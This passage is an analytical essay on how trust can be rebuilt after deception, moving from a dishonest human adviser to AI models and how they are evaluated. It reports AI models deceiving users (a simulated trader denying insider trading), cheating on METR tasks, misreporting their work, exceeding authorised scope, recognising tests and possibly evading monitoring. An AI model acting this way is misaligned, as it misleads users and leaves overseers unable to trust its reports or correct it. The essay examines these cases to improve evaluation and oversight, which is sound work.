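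| What the adviser does | Probability if he has reformed | Probability if he has not | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a good-looking report that nobody checks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Apologises | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Reports a loss that he could have hidden | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Pays for an independent audit of all his reports | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The unchecked report is no evidence of trustworthiness, because a skilled cheat can produce one as easily as an honest adviser can. After an ordinary mistake, the adviser could rebuild confidence by doing the job well for a few months, but after this deception, more reports that look good are not enough.

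An apology is nearly worthless for a similar reason. Almost anyone in the adviser's position would apologise, and would lose nothing by it, so an apology is weak evidence that he is sorry. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which people reminded of how many public apologies there had been lately were more likely to expect one and less likely to find it satisfying.

An apology can be more credible when the person making it also gives something up. *Is Trust for Sale?* notes that victims may discount verbal responses as cheap talk, especially if they have lost money, and suggests that financial compensation may be needed to back up the words. Compensation repairs the loss whatever the adviser's motives are, but it is weaker evidence of reform than the audit. A rich cheat might gladly pay one client to keep her from going to the regulator, whereas an adviser with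 more fabrications to hide has a strong reason to avoid an audit.

Reporting a loss that he could have hidden is the most direct evidence, because he hid one in July. Four such reports, if each is independent evidence, would raise the client's confidence from 0.20 to 0.96. But she can get them only when markets fall, and four bad months might take more than a year to arrive.

She also needs to know that the adviser thought he could hide the loss. If the bank now sends her its own statements every month, even a cheat will report losses truthfully. The checks that protect her savings therefore make his honesty harder to judge. She could learn more by occasionally checking past reports without warning him. Even then, a patient cheat might admit small losses to attract a larger deposit.

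Participants in the trust game faced the same problem in judging their partner. Returning $9 cost him half of the $18, so it was better evidence of trustworthiness than any note he could write, and participants who had not been lied to responded to it strongly. But a selfish partner might also have returned $9 once he noticed that people had stopped passing him money. Deceived participants had more reason to suspect this, because he had already pretended to be cooperative to get their money. This may be why fewer of them trusted him again after the same good conduct, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

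### Errors by automated aids and algorithms

Early experiments on trust in machines mostly studied error rather than deception. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, using an automated aid. The students expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was performing well, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when these were unwarranted.

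In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. They measured confidence as well as choices, so the result concerns both belief and reliance.

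These results differ from the pattern Kim's team found for people. Participants readily forgave an accountant for a single failure of competence, but they gave up on an algorithm for errors that any forecaster makes. One explanation is that people expect a machine to perform the same way every time. They can put a person's mistake down to tiredness or haste, but they take a machine's mistake as a sign of a fault that will recur. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research and reports that trust falls quickly after an algorithm's errors, especially on tasks people consider easy. This fits the explanation, since a machine that fails at an easy task seems likely to fail at harder ones.

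This reaction is sometimes reasonable. A calculator that gets one sum wrong is broken, and its owner should throw it away. But even the best forecaster will often be wrong, so anyone choosing between two forecasters should ask which is wrong more often. Participants who abandoned the better forecaster lost confidence because of an error, without considering how the alternative would have done.

### Bots that pass as people, and robots that apologise

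In a study published in 2019, some participants played against a bot that they thought was human, according to Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*. The game had 50 rounds, and in each one both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray the other. Both do best in the long run by cooperating, but each can gain in the short run from betrayal. Participants who thought the bot was human cooperated more than those who played against real people, while those who knew it was a bot cooperated less.

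At least 150 people played the bot in each condition. The researchers had hoped that people would learn from its behaviour, but Talal Rahwan, a senior author, said participants "just stuck to their prejudice". In a further experiment, advising participants to treat the bot as if it were human made no difference.

The game measured cooperation, which can come from many motives besides trust. It also did not test how people react to discovering a deception, since participants either knew from the start that their partner was a bot or did not know while they played. It does show that knowing a partner is a machine can reduce people's reliance on it even when it has done nothing wrong. In Schweitzer's game, five rounds of good conduct won back most of the people whom the partner had exploited without lying. Participants in the bot game remained reluctant to cooperate with a machine even after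 it had spent fifty rounds playing a strategy that would have benefited both players.

The researchers suggested asking the public for general consent to being occasionally deceived about whether they are talking to a bot. This might preserve the cooperation, but it could also make people suspicious of human partners and less willing to cooperate with them, since any voice on the telephone might be a bot.

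Other researchers have tried to repair people's trust in machines with the methods that people use on each other. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) describes a surge of such studies, with generally mixed results. One of the newer experiments, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, compares an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation and silence, each after a moral failure or a performance failure.

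Mixed results are not surprising if repairing trust depends on evidence. A robot's designers write its apology beforehand, and the robot will produce it whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. Users would learn more from hearing that the manufacturer had found and replaced the faulty part. But Szanton's team mentions a finding that children of six and seven accepted a robot's apology more readily than a person's, perhaps because they thought that people apologise merely out of convention.

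### Language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it harder to separate error from deception. Everett and colleagues note that these models have gained a reputation for "lying" to users because they can state falsehoods fluently and confidently. An unintended falsehood is not a lie, but users who think a model is lying may react as they would to a dishonest person. Everett and colleagues therefore distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which includes whether people regard the system as sincere.

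Many philosophers hold that people can only rely on such a system, not trust it, though this is disputed. Ordinary speakers seem less strict. In a preprint study that Everett's team cites, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

What people say about these systems often differs from what they do with them. The same review describes a cross-cultural study, also a preprint, in which participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out that many programmers use AI assistants even though they doubt their accuracy. They criticise studies that measure trust by how often programmers accept an assistant's suggestions, because someone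 short of time may accept code she does not trust.

This agrees with the trust game, in which deceived participants kept passing money to a partner they thought dishonest. It looks less like the results of 2003 and 2015, when people who lost confidence in a machine also tended to stop relying on it. The alternatives people had may explain some of the difference. Dietvorst's participants could switch to a human forecaster without penalty, while a programmer who gives up her assistant has to write the code herself. She can also test the code before using it, so she may lose only a few minutes to an error.

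A second difference is that users of a language model may not find out about its errors. Experimenters usually tell participants the right answer after each trial, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have nothing to check the reply against. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that users may rely on confidently expressed errors, and that a system's tendency to agree with its users can keep it from correcting them. Trust may fall quickly once people see an error, as the older experiments found, but last a long time because they seldom see one.

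Mirsky and colleagues also insist on separating failures of reliability from strategic deception, which can work by disclosing only some of the facts, without any false statement. The experiments on automated aids and forecasting algorithms cannot show how people respond to such deception, because the aids and algorithms did not mislead anyone on purpose. Schweitzer's design could be adapted to test this. Two groups would receive the same bad advice from a language model, and one group would then learn that the model gave it despite having the right answer available. If people react to machines as they do to each other, both groups should rely on the model less at first, and a run of good advice should restore the trust of fewer people in the group that knows the model misled them.

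## Judging whether an automated system is trustworthy

Suppose that in March the client moves her savings to a firm where an AI model chooses the investments and writes the monthly reports. She again has to decide whether to believe them, but she has different evidence. Before she uses the model, its developer can test it in many invented situations like the one her adviser faced in July and count how often it lies, which nobody could have done with the adviser. How much she can learn from the results depends partly on whether the model behaves differently in tests.

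### Trust or reliance

Some philosophers would say that the client can rely on the model but cannot trust it. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, replies to four kinds of sceptic. One points out that people feel disappointed, but not betrayed, when a computer loses their files. Another argues that trust requires good will, which a machine cannot have because it has no will. A third regards machines as neutral tools, so only the people who use them can be trusted. The fourth recommends starting from distrust, because some systems, including algorithms that judges use to assess defendants, have shown bias against marginalised groups.

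Chen answers that people now build so many of their plans around AI systems that "reliance" no longer describes their situation. This is not enough by itself because, as he admits, people are also vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them. He adds that AI systems have purposes, even if those purposes come from their designers. He also suggests that people may be trusting a whole "AI ecosystem", including the people who build and run the model.

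Pope thinks trust can rest on predictions alone, and that people can trust objects in this way. A carpenter who picks her "trusty" old hammer over an unfamiliar one trusts it because she knows from experience how it handles. Some critics say such trust is misplaced and that people should avoid it. Pope replies that this objection assumes such trust is possible, so the more pressing question is whether people should trust AI.

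The client can decide what to do without settling this dispute. She leaves her savings with the firm because she believes that the model will invest competently and report accurately. If the bank's records show that the model made up a figure, she should stop believing its reports, whether she trusts the model or merely relies on it. The dispute matters more for whether she has reason to feel betrayed, and by whom.

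### Trust that responds to the system

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) warns that users may distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to tell whether a user's trust is connected to the system's quality. In that paper, a contract is whatever a user trusts a system to do, and the system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. The user's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In that case, changing how well the system can keep the contract could change how much the user trusts it.

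In their example, a user trusts a model because it has an attractive screen. Rich developers tend to build both good screens and good models, so the screen is some evidence of quality. But if someone made the model worse and left the screen alone, the user would trust it as much as before. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. Chen discusses a more troubling example, in which designers give a machine the kind of face people tend to find trustworthy. The machine could then become much less reliable without losing anyone's trust.

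The client's trust would also be unwarranted if she read only the first paragraph of each report and the model always made that paragraph reassuring. If the firm replaced the model with a worse one, her confidence would not change. Her belief would also fail Nozick's sensitivity condition, since she would hold it even if it were false.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether trust is warranted. Researchers would measure how much people trust a model, secretly make it better or worse, and measure their trust again. The result would depend on how the model got worse. Suppose the client would notice if the reports stopped adding up but not if the model invented plausible gains. The definition requires only that some change in the model's trustworthiness could affect her trust, so noticing the inconsistent reports would be enough for her trust to count as warranted. This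 standard is too weak, because her trust should also respond to the kinds of failure that would do the most damage, including those that are hard to see.

The word "capable" in the definition is also a problem. The adviser was capable of reporting July's loss but chose not to. If a system might deceive its users, the definition should require that it keeps the contract when it can.

Most users cannot run such experiments, so they depend on someone else's tests. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust based on a system's behaviour is essentially trust in the evaluation method. Ideally, only a system able to keep the contract would pass the evaluation.

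### What counts as deception by a machine

A wrong figure in the model's report might be a mistake or a deception. Deception is usually defined as intentional, and people disagree about whether machines have intentions.

In 2020 the philosopher John Danaher distinguished three kinds of deception by robots. A robot may mislead people about the outside world, pretend to have an ability or inner state that it lacks, or conceal one that it has. For example, a household robot might say the door is locked when it is open, act as if it were fond of its owner, or turn its head away while another camera keeps recording her. Danaher thought concealment was the most serious kind and compared it to betrayal. He doubted that pretended fondness should count as deception if the robot consistently behaved that way.

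*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines deception by what a system does, without requiring a judgement about whether it has a mind. The paper illustrates the definition with a game. One player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. The other player sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. A strong signaller prefers to defend and a weak one prefers to retreat. The signaller gets 1 point for doing what it prefers and 2 points if the other player does not attack. The other player gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

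If the other player attacks only signallers that retreat, a weak signaller gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends, as a strong one does. The other player then learns nothing from a defence, and its best choice is not to attack, because nine in ten signallers are strong.

The weak signaller's defence is deceptive because it meets three conditions:

- The signaller defends in order to prevent an attack. If the other player were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points.
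- The other player falsely believes that the signaller is strong, meaning that it acts as if it knew this and would have attacked if it had known otherwise.
- The signaller does not itself believe that it is strong, because it would have defended either way.

Honest mistakes do not meet all three conditions for deception. A submarine that sends another the right location of a minefield does not deceive it if interference garbles the message. A tennis umpire who calls a ball in when it was out does not deceive the players if he believes his call.

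If the client's model reports a gain in a month of losses, this definition suggests two experiments. Her firm could run the model again with figures that show a gain, to see whether its report depends on the true figure. The firm could also tell the model that the client will stay whatever happens, to see whether it then reports the loss. If the model reports a gain regardless of the figures, and does so only when she might leave, it deceives her on this definition. Ward and colleagues admit that behaviour may not always reveal a system's beliefs and intentions, but such tests are easier to repeat on a model than on a human adviser.

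Pope describes a 2023 demonstration by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader for a struggling company. Someone told the model about a coming merger and warned that trading on this information was illegal. At first it used only public information. After another participant stressed that the company was counting on it, the model traded on the tip and later denied having done so. Pope mentions the case as possible evidence that advanced AI could respond to people's reliance on it, although the response here was illegal and deceptive.

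### What a test shows about other situations

A test shows how a system behaves in some scenarios, and people use the result to predict how it will behave in others. The prediction can fail if the scenarios differ. For example, a medical model may do well on patients like those in its training data but badly on patients with rarer features. Testers can reduce the differences by choosing more realistic cases, but this is harder if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

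Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term also covers models that only behave as if they recognised a test, so it does not imply consciousness. An evaluation-aware model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, like a driver who slows down only for speed cameras.

The problem affected a study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written principles against deception before acting, then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to a summary, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the researchers cautioned that the trained models might also have become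 better at recognising tests, and they had evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised one.

A rough calculation limits how much of o3's improvement could come from recognising tests. Suppose the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and that o3 always behaved well when it did. It would then have to recognise at least 97% of the tests for its rate of bad behaviour to fall from 13% to 0.4%. If it went from recognising none to recognising half, the rate would fall only to 6.5%, and something else must have caused the rest of the improvement. So the training probably did some good, unless o3 recognised almost every test. That is difficult to rule out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

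Evaluation awareness is an undercutting defeater: it weakens the support that good behaviour in a test gives to a belief about behaviour elsewhere. This is so even though recognising a test is not misconduct, and an honest model might do it as often as a dishonest one. The table shows how much the support weakens for a model that passes 100 tests. It assumes that an honest model always passes, that a dishonest one misbehaves in 5% of the tests it does not recognise and in none that it does, and that the tester starts with no idea which kind it is.

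| Share of tests a dishonest model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Confidence that the model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.99 |
| Half | 8% | 0.93 |
| Four in five | 36% | 0.74 |
| All | 100% | 0.50 |

In the last row, the tester has learned nothing, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would not help, just as a hundred good reports would not have helped the client detect a skilled cheat.

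A model's awareness that it is being tested is less reason to discount bad results than good ones. A model that misreports its work when it recognises a test is unlikely to be more honest when it doesn't recognise one. However, a model might treat an obvious test as a game and break rules it would follow in real work, so testers should be careful about assuming its worst behaviour is typical.

Newer models have made the problem more pressing. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Transformer, a publication about AI, replied that Astra was so aware of being evaluated that it might only be pretending to behave well. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding in November that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of evaluation awareness.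 He concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests. That goes beyond the evidence, since "more signs" could mean a small increase. But he is right that similar scores on alignment tests mean less if the newer model recognises more of the tests.

### One model, three measurements

A model can also make a test misleading by cheating to get a good score. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, met this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

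METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
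| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. An employer who only wants work done within the rules might prefer the first, which counts cheating as failure. But a model that copied the answer might have been able to solve the problem honestly, so this figure may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success probably overstates it, because real problems seldom come with hidden answers. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both errors but leaves METR with no data for several of the longer tasks. This makes the interval so wide that its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

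The cheating is evidence that the model will not follow the rules of a task, but it only weakens the support for beliefs about the model's ability. METR therefore used other evidence, including OpenAI's other benchmark scores, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its best competitors, so its judgement depended partly on trusting OpenAI, the model's developer.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

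A model that openly uses a loophole may be cheating, but it isn't deceiving anyone. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR were more serious, since they included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR still found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

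A clean record is evidence that a model is deceptive only if a deceptive model would be more likely than an honest one to have it. This can happen, because an honest but imperfect model should still make some visible mistakes, while a skilled deceiver might make none. If detected misconduct falls suddenly, soon after attempts at concealment, testers should therefore check whether their methods still work, but the fall alone would not justify believing that the model is deceptive.

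### Faulty tests without deception

A test can mislead people even if the model does nothing wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used to compare their models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 82 of them (59.4%) could reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring programming ability.

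A model looks worse than it is when the tests reject correct solutions, and better than it is when it has already seen the problems. If the tests rejected a correct solution to each of those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model could then score 95% only by luck or by remembering which solutions the tests accept.

The audit gave people reason to doubt how well these models could program, but no reason to think the models were dishonest. A model that reproduces an answer from its training data may be handling that problem as it would any other. People who had relied on the scores could look for a better test and still believe the models' reports about their own work. That is harder after a model has cheated and hidden it, because the model could also cheat on the new test and give false reports about its work.

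### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had shown higher levels of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

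Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not identify them. This makes it hard to tell how often the model misreported its work, or whether it did so to influence users. On Ward's definition, a false report would be a mistake if it was false because the model lost track of its own actions, but a deception if the model would have reported accurately had users been certain to approve its work. OpenAI's decision was reasonable in either case, because users who delegate long tasks often have only the model's account of what it did.

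The model had meanwhile become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said that it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its authorised scope, which suggests that the two changes may be connected. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may learn to ignore limits that would stop it from finishing, and to leave the obstacles out of its reports.

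OpenAI has since released two related models. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

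### Whether one deception counts against other versions

If an adviser lies to one client, his other clients have reason to worry, but his colleagues may be honest. How far distrust should extend is less obvious with an AI model, because thousands of people may use the same model at once and its developer may replace it within weeks.

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set by training that largely determine how the model responds. If one copy misreports its work, any other copy would be about as likely to do so in the same circumstances. One copy's misreporting is therefore evidence about all of them, much as the July report was evidence about the adviser's conduct towards everyone. But copies may work with different instructions and tools, and a copy that hides failed attempts on a long programming task may accurately summarise a page of figures. The client should ask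 not only whether her copy is the same model, but also whether it has similar opportunities and pressures to misreport.

Later versions are harder to judge. One reason to suspect them is that they may inherit the cause of the fault. OpenAI planned to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to omit obstacles, which resembles the earlier problem. However, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison does not show whether it improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

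However, retraining can change a model's behaviour far faster than an adviser could reform. OpenAI said it would look for the cause and reward the right behaviour in training. A user who refused to trust any later version would ignore any improvement this produced. Model names are also a poor guide to trustworthiness, since GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Astra share a version number but OpenAI released one and shelved the other.

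Retraining might remove a habit of misreporting, leave it unchanged, or teach the model to avoid it only in familiar tests. Suppose the developer gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An unchanged model would misreport in 10% of familiar tests, and the retrained model passes 50 of them. It then passes a set of new tests that would have a 50% chance of exposing a model that hides the habit.

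| What retraining did | Before testing | After 50 familiar tests | After the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the habit | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Changed nothing | 0.20 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| Taught the model to hide it in familiar tests | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

These invented numbers show why the new tests matter. The familiar tests almost rule out an unchanged model, and running more of them could hardly raise the developer's confidence above 0.75. An earlier deception should therefore count against a later version until it passes tests that could reveal whether the fault remains.

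People who also distrust the developer can point out that it chose the training methods and rewards. Problems with several models are stronger evidence against those methods than a problem with one. Engadget lists incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites and services, and OpenAI has said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

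But this is mainly evidence about OpenAI's ability to control its models, not about its honesty. A dishonest company would be less likely to disclose deception it found in its own model and give up a planned release. Users would have much more reason to distrust OpenAI's statements if it had known about the deception and released the model without telling them. A developer that discloses deception can therefore become more credible when it describes its models, even if users trust it less to make safe ones.

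### Evidence that would end confidence when it should

The client's confidence in her firm's model should lapse if the model starts to deceive her. That requires someone to collect evidence that would look different if the model were deceiving her.

Testers can first check their own methods by training a copy of the model to misreport its work and seeing whether their tests catch it. This applies to testers the experiment that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for users. If the altered copy passes, the original's good results should not reassure anyone. Catching the altered copy is a minimum requirement, because the tests may still miss a fault that arose by accident in ordinary training.

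Tests are more informative if they resemble real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation, based on the company's internal programming traffic, that OpenAI used to forecast misconduct. Such a simulation should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use, though testers cannot assume that the model will never tell them apart.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a model's reports in actual use, rather than in a test, with records it cannot alter. If the model misreports one time in a hundred, checking 300 randomly chosen reports gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is false. The client receives only twelve reports a year, so she could not do this alone. But her firm could check reports to all its clients, whereas the adviser's clients would have had to find one another before they could compare reports. Since the same model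 writes all the firm's reports, a false report to another client would give her reason to stop believing her own.

Random checks may come too late to stop rare but very harmful actions, such as emptying an account. The firm should prevent these by limiting what the model can do without a person's approval, however honest the model seems. Answering some questions also takes more access than a client or an outside tester usually has. METR says that testing a model just before release cannot establish whether training has merely taught it to evade monitoring, because finding this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

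The client should ask the firm who checks the reports, whether the checkers need the developer's permission to publish, and what result would make the firm stop using the model. She should also ask the firm to tell her whenever it switches to a new version of the model. A year of accurate reports from the old version would be weaker evidence about the new one, and she would not know to start checking again unless the firm told her.
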